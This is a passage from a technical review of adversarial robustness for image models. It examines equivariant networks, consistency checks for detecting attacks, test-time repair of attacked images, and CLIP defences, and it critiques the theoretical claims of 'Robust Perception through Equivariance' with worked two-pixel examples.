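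A ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with only rotation-equivariant convolutions, trained without attacked images, had the following accuracy under PGD. The bounds are for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255.

| Bound | Accuracy under PGD |
|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 64.96% |
| 0.03 | 52.37% |
| 0.05 | 37.80% |
| 0.10 | 12.46% |

An ordinary network with adversarial training scored 67.0%, 54.0% and 42.1% at the first three bounds. If the results hold up, equivariant layers provide almost the same robustness without the extra computation of generating attacks during training.

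However, the paper tests only FGSM and PGD, and PGD can greatly overstate robustness. In a study by Pérez and colleagues, the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier kept 50.20% accuracy under a 30-step PGD attack but only 4.23% under AutoAttack with the same perturbation bound. The obvious next step is to test the equivariant network with AutoAttack.

The benefit also varied between designs and datasets. Among networks with equivariant layers only at the start, the one with rotation and scale branches was the most robust on CIFAR-10. But on images with corruptions such as fog and blur, its average accuracy at a bound of 0.01 was 2.95%, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% for a network with only the rotation branch.

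### A possible trade-off

In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues argue that spatial and pixel-level robustness conflict. They prove a quantitative trade-off in a simple statistical setting and support it with experiments on equivariant models. The proof, in the paper's supplement, uses a cyclic code, which is a set of patterns that contains every circular shift of each of its members. Any two patterns differ in at least 3/8 of their positions. The adversary may change each of the d input values by at most 4/√d, a limit that shrinks as the input grows.

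A variation on the two-pixel example, separate from their proof, shows how this conflict can arise. Let the pixel values be relative to mid-grey, with one class at (1, −0.8) and the other at (−1, 0.8). The original model, 3x₁ − x₂, outputs 3.8 and −3.8, and an attacker has to change each pixel by just over 0.95 to alter either answer. Averaging over the flip gives x₁ + x₂, which still separates the classes but outputs only 0.2 and −0.2, so a change of just over 0.1 per pixel is enough. The flip turns each class into something close to the other, so a model that must ignore the flip can't use which pixel is brighter, the most reliable evidence of the class.

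This suggests that the trade-off depends on the task. Left-turn and right-turn arrows have the same problem under flips, whereas cats and trucks do not. Kamath and colleagues and *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* could also both be right, because an equivariant network may start with more pixel-level robustness than an ordinary one and still lose some of it as it becomes more robust to spatial changes.

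### Why an exactly equivariant model always passes the check

If a model is exactly equivariant under a transformation, its outputs for an image and its transformed copy always agree, even when the image has been attacked. With the averaged two-pixel model, an attacker who lowers both pixels from 1 to −0.1 gets an output of −0.2 in both views. The answer is wrong, but the cosine is 1, as it is for the clean image. Every image gets the same score, so a detector that uses only this transformation has an AUROC of 0.5. Repair by optimisation can't use the transformation either, because a constant score has zero gradient.

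A defender who averages a model's outputs over several transformed views of an image can use the mean as the answer and flag a possible attack when the separate outputs disagree, with no extra runs of the network. The outputs of a network with equivariant layers already agree under the transformations in its symmetry group, so the defender has to check it with a transformation outside that group, such as a change of scale for a network built around quarter turns.

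## Repairing an attacked image by optimising for equivariance

Averaging and equivariant layers force a model's outputs to agree for any image. Repair instead uses an ordinary model and changes the suspect image until the outputs agree. The attacker raised the classification loss, but the defender can't lower it directly, because computing it requires the correct label. Repair methods therefore optimise a substitute that depends only on the image and usually gets worse when an attack succeeds.

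### Repair by rotation prediction

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, used a network with one shared encoder, which turns the image into features, and two heads that work from those features. One head classifies the image. The other solves an auxiliary task whose answer needs no human label. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. When a suspect image x arrives, the weights stay fixed and the repair looks for the change r that solves

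minimise L_aux(x + r) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ v,

where v is the repair bound, the largest change that the repair may make to any pixel value. The algorithm is PGD, except that it lowers the auxiliary loss instead of raising the classification loss.

In rotation prediction, the software turns the image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the auxiliary head has to recognise the angle of each copy. The training loss is

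L_aux = −Σ ln q_ω,

where q_ω is the probability that the head gives to the correct angle ω. If every correct angle gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.42. If each gets 0.6, the loss is 2.04. An attack on the classifier distorts the shared features and so tends to raise this loss as well. The repair changes pixels to make the angles recognisable again, in the hope that the restored features also help the classifier. For the repair itself, Shi and colleagues replaced this loss with a mean squared error, which gave better accuracy under attack.

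The goal of the repair is to find any nearby image that the network classifies correctly, rather than to recover the original. The original is ambiguous because different clean images can lead to the same attacked image.

The defender also has to choose v without knowing the size of the attack. Shi and colleagues try several bounds for each image and keep the smallest one that minimises the auxiliary loss. In their tests, the average loss stopped falling at a bound slightly above the attack's true size. They found that a few large steps worked better than many small ones, which could get stuck close to the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, they used five steps of 4 levels each, on the scale from 0 to 255. Large steps leave some noise in the image, so they trained the network on noisy images.

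Their paper also contains an early version of repair by agreement, called label consistency. It needs no second head, because it compares the classifier's own logits for the image and for a flipped and cropped copy:

L_aux = ‖Z(x) − Z(a(x))‖²,

where a is the flip and crop. One view is always the whole image, so that every pixel takes part in the comparison.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, under a PGD attack aimed only at the classifier, repair raised accuracy from 0.47% to 38.53% with rotation prediction and from 0.15% to 51.42% with label consistency. These results aren't entirely comparable, because training on rotation prediction had already lowered the small network's accuracy on clean images to 73.64%, compared with 86.36% for label consistency. On a larger network, the two repairs reached similar accuracy, 51.90% with rotation prediction and 53.58% with label consistency.

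### Contrastive repair

Shi and colleagues have to train the whole network for its auxiliary task. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, start from a finished classifier and add a two-layer network to its last features before the logits. They train only the added part, on clean images. It turns each view of an image into a list of numbers z, and the contrastive loss rewards lists that are similar for views of the same image and different for views of different images:

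L_s = −ln [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ].

Here zᵢ and zⱼ come from two views of the suspect image, and the sum also includes views of other, randomly chosen images. The repair minimises the average loss over the pairs of views. Suppose τ is 0.2, the value used in training, and there is one other image. If the two views have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and the first has a cosine of 0.1 with the other image, the loss is 0.02. If an attack changes these cosines to 0.5 and 0.3, the loss rises to 0.31.

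The views are random crops with altered colours. Mao and colleagues left out blurring, a common choice in contrastive learning, because it made the repair favour overly smooth changes. They ran 40 steps with a repair bound twice the attack bound. A later re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), describes the method as using two or four views of each image.

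Images that the repair returned to their original class still had features far from the clean ones. On average, the distance fell by only about 10% compared with the attacked image. Apparently, a small movement was enough to cross back over the class boundary.

*Robust Perception through Equivariance*, by four of the same researchers and two others, argues that rotation prediction and contrastive repair each impose a single constraint per image. Strictly, rotation prediction involves four angles and the contrastive loss can compare several pairs of views, but each comparison concerns the image as a whole. A street scene with sky at the top is easy to orient even if the model labels a car as a person, so reducing the rotation loss may do little to correct that label. The contrastive loss works best when one object fills the image. In a street scene, one random crop might show a car and another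 a building, and their features should not match.

### The equivariance repair step by step

The equivariance repair directly raises the consistency score S of the model's own features, without an auxiliary head or extra training. The algorithm in *Robust Perception through Equivariance* works as follows.

1. Copy the suspect image x to a working image x′.
2. Make the eight transformed copies of x′ that the score uses: four resized, one flipped, two slightly rotated and one with altered colours. Run the network on x′ and all eight copies, undo the transformations on the features, and compute S(x′).
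3. Compute the gradient of S with respect to every pixel value of x′, and normalise it.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to the gradient.
5. Move each pixel value up or down by the step size η, according to the sign of the noisy gradient.
6. If a value now differs from its starting value in x by more than v, move it back to the limit.
7. Repeat from step 2, with less noise each time. After T rounds, run the model on x′ and use its prediction.

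Steps 3 to 6 amount to the update

x′ ← Π( x′ + η · sign( ∇S(x′)/scale + noise ) ),

which has the same form as the PGD attack, apart from the objective and the noise. The gradient reaches each pixel through all nine versions of the image, so one change to x′ can alter every output at once. Twenty rounds take 180 forward and 180 backward passes through the network.

The noise comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method for sampling from a probability distribution by taking noisy gradient steps. The noise is meant to keep the repair from settling too early on a poor local optimum. The paper gives its variance in round t as (T − 1 − t)/T, where T is the number of rounds. The paper numbers the rounds from 1 to T, which would make the last variance negative, so the count presumably starts at 0. With 20 rounds, the variance then falls from 0.95 to 0.

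Noise matters most for pixels with small gradients. Suppose the normalised gradient has a standard deviation of 1 across the image. In the first round, a pixel with a gradient of 3 moves in the right direction about 99.9% of the time. A pixel with a gradient of 0.1 does so only 54% of the time. Without noise, both would always take a full step, even though the second gradient carries much less information. The actual effect depends on how the software normalises the gradient, which the paper does not specify.

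The repair bounds differ between experiments. In this table, the bounds are on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Attack bound | Repair bound v |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes, ordinary training | 4 | 6 |
| PASCAL VOC, ordinary training | 4 | 6 |
| COCO, ordinary training | 4 | 5 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 4 | 8 |
| Cityscapes, adversarial training | 4 | 10 |

Each bound is a fixed multiple of the attack bound, which a real defender would not know. Shi and colleagues' procedure for choosing v for each image avoids this problem. The paper states that all repairs ran for 20 steps, but its description of the COCO segmentation experiment appears to give a setting of two.

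For the three ordinary models, the paper sets the step size at twice the repair bound. Taken literally, this means that every step leaves each pixel value at one end of its allowed range. On Cityscapes, for example, a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere from 114 to 126, and each step moves it by 12. A first step up takes it to 132, and the projection returns it to 126. A step down then takes it to 114. The repair therefore searches for the best combination of pixel values to raise and lower, always by the full bound.

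Such a repair cannot restore the clean image exactly. If the attack raised a pixel's value from 116 to 120, the repair changes it to 114 or 126, which is 2 or 10 levels from the original. The repair also changes every pixel of an unattacked image by 6 levels, which may be one reason it lowers accuracy on clean images.

### The repair on two pixels

In the two-pixel example, the model is F(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, and the attack changes the clean image (1, 1) to (0.4, 1.6). The output falls from 2 to −0.4.

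The cosine of two single numbers depends only on their signs, so it has no useful gradient. A smoother score is minus the squared difference between the two outputs. They differ by

(3x₁ − x₂) − (3x₂ − x₁) = 4(x₁ − x₂),

so the score is −16(x₁ − x₂)². At (0.4, 1.6), its gradient is (38.4, −38.4), and the repair raises the first pixel and lowers the second.

With a repair bound of 0.6, the first pixel can rise no higher than 1 and the second can fall no lower than 1, so (1, 1) is the only image within the bound whose two pixels are equal. At (1, 1), the output returns from −0.4 to 2. The repair undoes the attack exactly, without using the correct answer or the clean image.

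The repair works this well because the clean image is perfectly symmetric. Suppose instead that the clean image is (1, 0.5), with an output of 2.5, and the attack changes each pixel by 0.7. The attacked image is (0.3, 1.2), with an output of −0.3. With a repair bound of 0.7 and small steps, both pixels end at 0.75, and the output is 1.5. The answer is correct again, but the repaired image differs from the clean one and is more consistent.

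Large steps can also overshoot. If the repair bound for the image (0.4, 1.6) is 0.9 and the step size is 1.8, the first step ends at (1.3, 0.7), with a correct output of 3.2. The gradient then reverses, and the second step ends at (−0.5, 2.5), with an incorrect output of −4. Without noise, the repair keeps alternating between these two images, and after 20 steps it ends on the incorrect one. This two-pixel example exaggerates the risk, since a real image has hundreds of thousands of values that need not all reverse together. But it shows why the step size and the number of steps can affect the result even when the objective is sound.

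### Comparing every position or only the average

*Robust Perception through Equivariance* tests whether undoing the transformation helps by comparing its method with an invariance baseline that uses the same eight transformations and optimiser. The baseline does not move each copy's features back to their original positions. After a flip, the features of a car on the left of the image are on the right of the feature map, so comparing the two maps position by position would match the car with whatever was on the opposite side of the image. The baseline therefore averages each copy's features over all positions and compares the averages.

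Averaging discards the location of each feature. For example, a feature might be 1 where the network detects a car and 0 elsewhere. Across a row of four positions, the original image might give 1, 0, 0, 0, while a transformed copy, once mapped back, gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The network has placed the car at opposite ends of the row, but both averages are 0.25, so the invariance score indicates perfect agreement. Comparing the rows position by position gives a cosine similarity of 0.

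Equivariance constrains each position, so eight transformations of a 100 by 100 map give up to 80,000 comparisons instead of eight. The comparisons are not independent, because neighbouring positions depend on largely the same pixels. They all feed into a single score, but that score reaches its maximum only if the features match everywhere, up to their overall size, so a mislabelled car in one corner still affects the gradient.

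The paper tests the argument for dense constraints by using only random subsets of the available constraints. Accuracy under attack rose with the number of constraints for both semantic segmentation and instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately. This supports the argument, but using more positions also makes the gradient less noisy, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

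Contrastive repair uses other images to prevent the trivial solution in which all images get the same features. The equivariance score has no such safeguard, and a blank grey image might score very well. The repair avoids this because the weights stay fixed and no pixel can change by more than v, which is too little to erase the scene. Within that limit, the objective still allows the repair to raise the score by weakening details that make the views differ.

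### Which transformations help

The paper also reports results for repairing attacked Cityscapes images with one kind of transformation at a time. Without repair, the ordinarily trained model scored 1.31 mIoU under PGD.

| Transformation | Equivariance | Invariance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resizing | 26.00 | 9.90 |
| Horizontal flip | 20.50 | 9.56 |
| Rotation up to 15 degrees | 17.03 | 9.75 |
| Rotation of 90 degrees or more | 8.61 | 9.60 |

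Resizing alone recovered most of the 30.76 mIoU that the full set of eight transformations reached under PGD. The paper doesn't state how many copies each test used. The full method uses four resized copies and only one flipped copy, so if the tests used the same numbers, some of the advantage of resizing may come from having more copies.

Large rotations gave the worst results, and were the only case in which optimising for equivariance did worse than optimising for invariance. The model is inconsistent under such rotations even on clean images, so maximising agreement pushes the image towards a property that clean images lack. Repair, like detection, therefore needs transformations under which the model is consistent on clean images.

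The invariance scores barely depend on the transformation, ranging from 9.56 to 9.90. If the gain came from agreement between particular views, a flip and a large rotation should give different results. Perhaps almost any optimisation of the pooled features disturbs the attack enough to recover 8 or 9 points, though adding random noise to the image raised the score only from 1.31 to 1.47. Equivariance with large rotations gave a similar gain of about 7 points. With flips, small rotations and resizing, equivariance scored 7 to 16 points higher than invariance, and this extra gain is more specific to equivariance.

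Adding noise to the gradient also helped a lot. The paper reports results with and without noise only for COCO, where the repair of PGD-attacked images reached 24.51 mIoU with noise and 16.68 without it. The first figure matches the main COCO result, so this comparison probably used the same settings. If the repair took only two steps, noise was added only in the first, because its variance falls to 0 in the last. A repair of two very large steps depends heavily on the result of the first, so noise might help less with more or shorter steps.

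### Scores after repair

The repair raised the average consistency score above its level on clean images in all four datasets.

| Dataset | Clean images | Attacked images | Repaired images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cityscapes | 0.694 | 0.448 | 0.713 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.921 |
| COCO | 0.901 | 0.774 | 0.914 |
| ImageNet | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The paper describes this as restoring equivariance to the level of clean images. The score does reach that level, but the algorithm maximises it directly, and nothing limits the score to the clean level. The extra consistency comes from the optimisation and does not mean that repaired images are better than clean ones.

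Accuracy recovers much less than the equivariance score. Repaired Cityscapes images have a higher score than clean ones, but the ordinary model reaches only 30.76 mIoU on repaired PGD-attacked images, compared with 58.29 on clean images without repair. After repair, the model gives nearly the same prediction in every view, but much of that prediction is still wrong. A defender therefore can't use a high score after repair as a sign that the repair worked.

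The repair could be improved by stopping once the score reaches the normal level for clean images, which would avoid some unnecessary changes. This would not help on ImageNet, where attacked images already score as high as clean ones. The repair still improved the classifier's accuracy there, so its benefit cannot come from returning the average score to its clean level. The gradient of the score may point in a useful direction even when the score looks normal.

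### Repairs for vision-language models

Recent work on repair has concentrated on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP turns an image into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a cat", has the closest embedding. Adversarial training can make CLIP less accurate on the wide range of images it otherwise handles. Many applications also use one of a few public versions of CLIP, so an attacker can often prepare an attack using the same weights as the target.

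Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, change the image, as the equivariance repair does, but their objective contains no transformed copies. It moves the embedding f(x) as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

The reasoning is that a successful attack has put the embedding in the wrong place, so moving the embedding away from there should help. Two gradient steps are enough in most of the experiments. However, the method has no target to move the embedding towards, and it would also push a clean image away from its correct embedding.

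To prevent this, Xing and colleagues first add random noise n to the image and measure the relative drift

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

If τ is at least 0.2, they treat the image as clean and add only that noise. If τ is lower, they run the counterattack. The final change is a weighted average of the initial noise and the results of the two steps, with weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7% under their default settings.

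A low drift marks an image as suspicious because attacked images were unusually stable under small noise, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". They drifted disproportionately only under stronger noise. Attacked images are still less consistent than clean ones under flips and changes of scale, because these disrupt the perturbation's alignment with the network's filters, while faint random noise leaves it intact. An image pushed deep into a wrong region could therefore look stable under noise but inconsistent under a flip. Xing and colleagues measured false stability for PGD attacks, so it might not hold for an attack that stops just past the class boundary.

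Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, make many altered views of the image but decided against maximising their agreement. Earlier methods for adapting CLIP to a single image minimise the entropy H of the average prediction p̄ over the views. Sheng and colleagues split this entropy into two terms:

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵇ) + average of KL(pᵇ ‖ p̄),

where pᵇ is the prediction for view b. The first term is low when each prediction is confident. The second is low when the predictions agree. R-TPT keeps the first term and drops the second.

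Making the predictions for different views agree can worsen a correct one. Suppose the attacked image gives the wrong class a probability of 0.95 and the correct class 0.05, while an altered view gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The wrong class leads in the average, by 0.625 to 0.375. The entropy of the average is 0.66 nats, of which 0.40 comes from the uncertainty of the two predictions and 0.26 from their disagreement. The easiest way to lower the disagreement is to pull both predictions towards the average, which moves the second towards the wrong class. If the method instead lowers only each prediction's own uncertainty, the second becomes more confident in the correct class.

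This does not refute the equivariance repair, because R-TPT adjusts the text prompts that define the classes and leaves the image and its features unchanged. Since the perturbation remains, the views can agree only if the boundaries between classes move, and the confident wrong prediction strongly influences where they move. The equivariance repair changes the pixels, which can weaken the perturbation itself. In principle it carries the same risk, though, because it can also reach agreement by spoiling the good views.

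R-TPT still uses similarity between views, but to decide how much each view counts in the final prediction. It averages the cosine similarity between each view's features and those of its nearest neighbours among the other views, and gives more weight to views with a higher average. In one ImageNet example, the attacked original resembled the other views so little that its weight was almost zero. This weighting is close to a consistency detector that discards the suspect view instead of reporting an attack.

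Averaged over eight datasets, CLIP's accuracy under PGD was 2.4%. A plain ensemble of the altered views reached 41.3% and R-TPT reached 45.8%, so most of the gain came from ensembling the views rather than from tuning the prompts or weighting the votes. On clean images, R-TPT scored 53.7%, the plain ensemble 50.6% and CLIP alone 53.2%.

The averages under attack include an implausible result on a dataset of aircraft, where each of the six methods has exactly the same accuracy with and without the attack. This includes undefended CLIP, whose accuracy fell almost to zero on the other seven datasets. Without the aircraft dataset, the averages are about 0.5% for CLIP, 44.8% for the plain ensemble and 49.9% for R-TPT, and the ranking is unchanged. The attacks targeted CLIP before any adaptation, so these figures apply only to attackers who ignore the defence.

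Two papers from June 2026 make further use of multiple views. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* adds guidance from several views to the counterattack, which had relied on the original image alone. *SS-TPT* continues the work on prompts by scoring the quality of each view and using the scores to tune the prompts and make the final prediction. It reports strong robustness even with few views.

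## Theoretical arguments that consistency restores accuracy

*Robust Perception through Equivariance* gives two theorems to support its methods. The first is meant to explain why repair improves accuracy, and the second why disagreement between views can be used to estimate error. Neither theorem guarantees that a consistent prediction is correct.

### A ceiling on accuracy

The first theorem extends an earlier one by Mao and colleagues from a single self-supervised value to k values, S₁ to S_k. A self-supervised value is something a network can predict about an image without a human label, such as whether two crops come from the same photograph. For the equivariance repair, the values are the entries of the feature map, which an attack corrupts and the repair is supposed to restore.

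A lemma links the theorem to the repair. It treats ordinary prediction as predicting the label Y from the attacked image Xₐ and the corrupted values, and prediction after repair as predicting Y from Xₐ and the restored values. The treatment of prediction after repair is approximate because the derivation uses only the most probable repaired image instead of summing over all possible ones.

The theorem relies on mutual information, I(Y; S), which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about Y. The conditional version, I(Y; S | Xₐ), is the reduction for someone who already has the attacked image. The main premises are

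I(Y; Sᵢ | Xₐ) > 0 and I(Y; Sᵢ | Xₐ, Sⱼ) > 0 for i ≠ j.

Each restored value must add information about the label beyond what the attacked image and one of the other values together provide. The theorem also assumes that the n classes are equally common and that the classifier does better than chance.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which applies to any predictor with error rate p:

H(Y | what the predictor knows) ≤ h(p) + p · log₂(n − 1).

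The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the label. On the right, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong, and the second term allows for not knowing which other class is correct. The right side grows with p up to the error rate of random guessing, so any remaining uncertainty sets a minimum error rate and therefore a maximum accuracy.

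For example, suppose there are two classes and the attacked image leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. The last term is then zero, and h(p) reaches 0.5 at an error rate of 11%, so no predictor can exceed 89% accuracy. If a restored value removes 0.2 bits, the maximum accuracy rises to about 94.7%. Repeating the argument gives c₀ < c₁ < … < c_k, where cᵢ is the maximum accuracy with i restored values.

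The premises do not quite support this whole chain, because they consider only pairs of values. Suppose there are four classes, numbered with two binary digits, and the attacked image reveals neither digit. Let S₁ be the first digit, S₂ the second, and S₃ whether the two match. Each value provides one bit, even when one of the others is known, so the premises hold. But S₁ and S₂ together identify the class, so S₃ cannot raise the ceiling. The chain would follow from a stronger premise, that each value adds information to all the earlier ones, but this is harder to believe for the thousands of overlapping comparisons in a feature map.

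In support of the theorem, *Robust Perception through Equivariance* plots accuracy under attack rising as log(K) goes from 1 to 5, where K is the number of constraints (10 to 100,000 if the logarithm is base 10). However, the plot shows accuracy itself rather than the ceiling on accuracy, which is what the theorem concerns. The number of constraints also isn't the only factor, since large rotations provide thousands of constraints but helped far less than flips.

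### Where the extra information could come from

The repair computes its output from the attacked image, a fixed network and random noise. The noise is independent of the label. The network's weights reflect the labels of its training images, but they are the same for every new image and reveal nothing further about the label of this one. The label can therefore influence the repaired image X′ only through the attacked image, which makes the three a chain, Y → Xₐ → X′. For any such chain, the data-processing inequality states that

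I(Y; X′) ≤ I(Y; Xₐ).

X′ contains no information about Y beyond what the attacked image Xₐ already contains, so I(Y; X′ | Xₐ) = 0. The restored values come from running the fixed network on X′ and its transformed copies, so they add no information about Y either. The theorem's first premise is therefore false for every value the repair computes.

Mao and colleagues use the same reasoning in their own proof, but only for the corrupted value. They conclude that this value adds no information about the label because the attacked image determines it. The attacked image also determines the restored value, apart from the noise, but they do not apply the reasoning to that value.

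The restored value could instead mean the correct answer to the self-supervised task. In Mao and colleagues' contrastive task, this answer is 1 for two views of the same image and 0 otherwise. The software can assign these answers without examining the image because it generated the views. The answers are the same whether the image shows a cat or a truck, so they carry no information about the label. A requirement that all views agree also carries no information about the label, because it is the same for every image.

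The premise becomes plausible if Sᵢ is the feature that the clean image would have produced. If an attack turned a cat and a dog into nearly the same image, one could still distinguish them by their original features. But the defender does not have the clean image, and maximising agreement does not reveal it. Even when the contrastive repair returned an image to its original class, its features remained far from those of the clean image.

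### Why a higher ceiling may not help

Even if the ceiling rose, accuracy could still fall. In the two-class example, a classifier's accuracy could drop from 70% to 65% while the ceiling rises from 89% to 94.7%.

The theorem also includes the claim that the lower bounds on accuracy satisfy b₀ ≤ b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_k. The only support in the proof is the remark that additional information will not make the lower bound worse. That is true of a predictor that can ignore unhelpful information, but a fixed network has to process whatever image the repair produces. The equivariance repair does make predictions worse on clean images.

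The ceiling is probably not what limits accuracy under attack. People can usually still recognise an attacked image, so it must retain most of the information about its label. An untargeted attack may even add some, because the attacker uses the correct label to choose the perturbation. The ordinary Cityscapes model therefore collapsed under attack mainly because it used the information in the image badly.

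### How repair can help without adding information

A more modest explanation is that repair helps a fixed, imperfect model use information that the attacked image already contains.

To see how this works, add a second class to the two-pixel example. The model is still F(x) = 3x₁ − x₂. The clean image (1, 1) should give a positive output, and a new clean image, (−1, −1), should give a negative one. Assume that both classes are equally common. With changes of 0.6 per pixel, the attack produces these images:

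| Clean image | Attacked image | Output under attack | Repaired image | Output after repair |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| (1, 1) | (0.4, 1.6) | −0.4 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.4, −1.6) | 0.4 | (−1, −1) | −2 |

The model gets both attacked images wrong, although the sum of the pixels, 2 in one and −2 in the other, is enough to tell them apart. Each attacked image therefore contains the full bit of information about its label, and the highest possible accuracy is already 100%. Making the two pixels equal repairs the images and raises accuracy from 0% to 100% without adding any information, even though the theorem's premise is false.

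Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that processing can increase. Their example is an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it contains as much Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader with limited means can predict far more from the plain text. They define the usable information for a set V of permitted predictors as

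I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve, without X in the first term and with X in the second.

In the two-pixel example, let V contain the fixed model and every constant guess, and use the logistic function to turn the model's output into a probability. On the attacked images, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40, which is worse than always guessing 0.5, so the usable information is 0 bits. After repair, the probability is 0.88 and the usable information is 0.82 bits. V includes the constant guesses because the definition requires that a predictor can ignore its input. A fixed network used alone cannot do this, so a bad repair can harm it.

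Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show that processing the data before classification can help even a good classifier, although it can never improve the accuracy of the best possible classifier, which knows the true probabilities. They consider a classifier that estimates the centre of each of two classes from a limited number of training examples. Using approximate formulas for the error rate, they prove that suitably reducing the number of dimensions always helps when both classes have equally many training examples.

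For example, with 1,000 dimensions, ten training examples per class and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, their formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions while preserving the distance between the class centres lowers the error rate to about 10%. The best possible classifier would have an error rate of 2.3% in both cases, so processing brings the practical classifier closer to the same limit.

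This proof does not cover repair directly, because it assumes the classifier is retrained on the processed data. Turgeman and Tirer also mention a case closer to repair, in which a trained classifier receives data unlike its training data. They consider it trivial that processing should help in that case if it makes the new data more like the training data. An attacked image is one kind of unfamiliar data, so repair should help if it makes the image look more like a training image to the network. Higher consistency alone does not show that this happens, so it has to be tested experimentally.

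### Estimating error from the spread of predictions

The second theorem, in the appendix of *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, concerns detection. It estimates a model's average error on an image from how much its predictions vary between views.

For each pixel, let Y be the correct value and Z₀ the model's prediction on the untransformed image. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of its predictions over the transformed copies, with each transformation undone. The theorem makes two assumptions:

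(Z₀ − μ)/σ ~ N(0, 1)

Y − μ ~ N(0, B²),

where N(m, s²) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The first treats the original prediction as a random draw from the predictions for the different views. The second treats the error of the mean prediction as random noise with a fixed standard deviation B.

The model's error is |Z₀ − Y|. If the two sources of randomness are independent, Z₀ − Y is normally distributed with variance σ² + B². The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The theorem therefore estimates the average error as

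0.80 × the average of √(σ² + B²) over the pixels.

For example, the estimate is 0.40 when σ = 0.3 and B = 0.4, and it is still 0.32 if σ falls to 0. Even when both assumptions hold, perfect agreement does not imply a correct prediction, because the bias B remains.

The theorem also bounds the difference between the true average and this estimate. For n pixels with errors between a and b, the bound is (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/n). The theorem states that the bound holds with probability at least δ, but the proof implies 1 − δ. For a Cityscapes image resized to 680 by 340 pixels, the bound at 95% probability is only 0.4% of the range of possible errors.

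That precision depends on errors at different pixels being independent, which is unrealistic because a model that misses a car mislabels many neighbouring pixels at once. If errors occurred in blocks of 1,000 pixels, the image would contain only about 231 independent errors, and the limit would rise to about 11% of the range.

The two assumptions come from Mi, Wang and colleagues (2022), who also assume in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* that the two sources of randomness are independent. They found that the assumptions held "to some degree" in practice. Their experiments covered image enlargement and depth estimation, where each output is a number, and did not include attacks.

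Segmentation fits the assumptions less well, because a label is either right or wrong. If a pixel is labelled car in six of eight views, and car counts as 1 and any other label as 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The expression (Z₀ − μ)/σ can only be 0.58 or −1.73, so it doesn't follow a bell curve. If all eight views give the same label, σ is 0 and the expression is undefined. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* nevertheless describes the assumptions as reasonable for segmentation.

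### An error shared by every view

An attacker can violate either assumption, with opposite effects on the detector. A standard attack targets the original view, so Z₀ is no longer a random draw. The original view might then give a pedestrian's pixel a 0.02 probability of being a person, while the transformed copies still give about 0.95. This violates the first assumption but helps the detector, which compares every copy with the original and finds a large difference.

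Suppose the attack works in every view, and the predicted probability is 0.02 in all of them. The correct value is 1, so the error is 0.98, but σ is 0. If B is 0.1 on clean images, the theorem gives an estimated error of only 0.08. The second assumption has failed, because the mean prediction is off by nearly ten standard deviations. The attacker has also pushed the mean prediction in a chosen direction, so averaging over many pixels does not cancel the error.

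A defender could set B high enough to allow for such errors, but the spread would then hardly affect the estimate. With B = 1, the estimated error is 0.80 when σ is 0 and 0.83 when σ is 0.3. Mi and colleagues show that the correlation between spread and error falls to zero as the bias grows without limit. The theorem more plausibly applies to fog or blur, which no one has optimised to produce the same error in every view, and the score detected many natural corruptions.

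### Correct views agree, but agreeing views can be wrong

Let y be the correct segmentation map and suppose the model labels every view correctly, so that F(gᵢ(x)) = gᵢ(y) for every transformation gᵢ. Undoing each transformation gives

gᵢ⁻¹(F(gᵢ(x))) = gᵢ⁻¹(gᵢ(y)) = y,

so all the views agree. It follows that if two views give a pixel different labels, at least one of them is wrong, provided the transformations preserve the correct labels. This holds for labels but not for features, which can differ between views even when every label is correct.

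Agreement between views does not guarantee accuracy, because the map they all give may differ from the correct map y. For example, a row of four pixels with three classes has 81 possible maps. A model could give any one of them consistently across views, and 80 of them would be wrong.

Agreement is therefore good evidence of correctness only if consistent errors are rare, or if an attacker would need a large perturbation to cause them. Whether either condition holds depends on the model. In the two-pixel examples, fooling both views took about twice as much change as fooling one for 3x₁ − x₂, but no extra change for x₁ + x₂.

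## What repair recovers and what it costs

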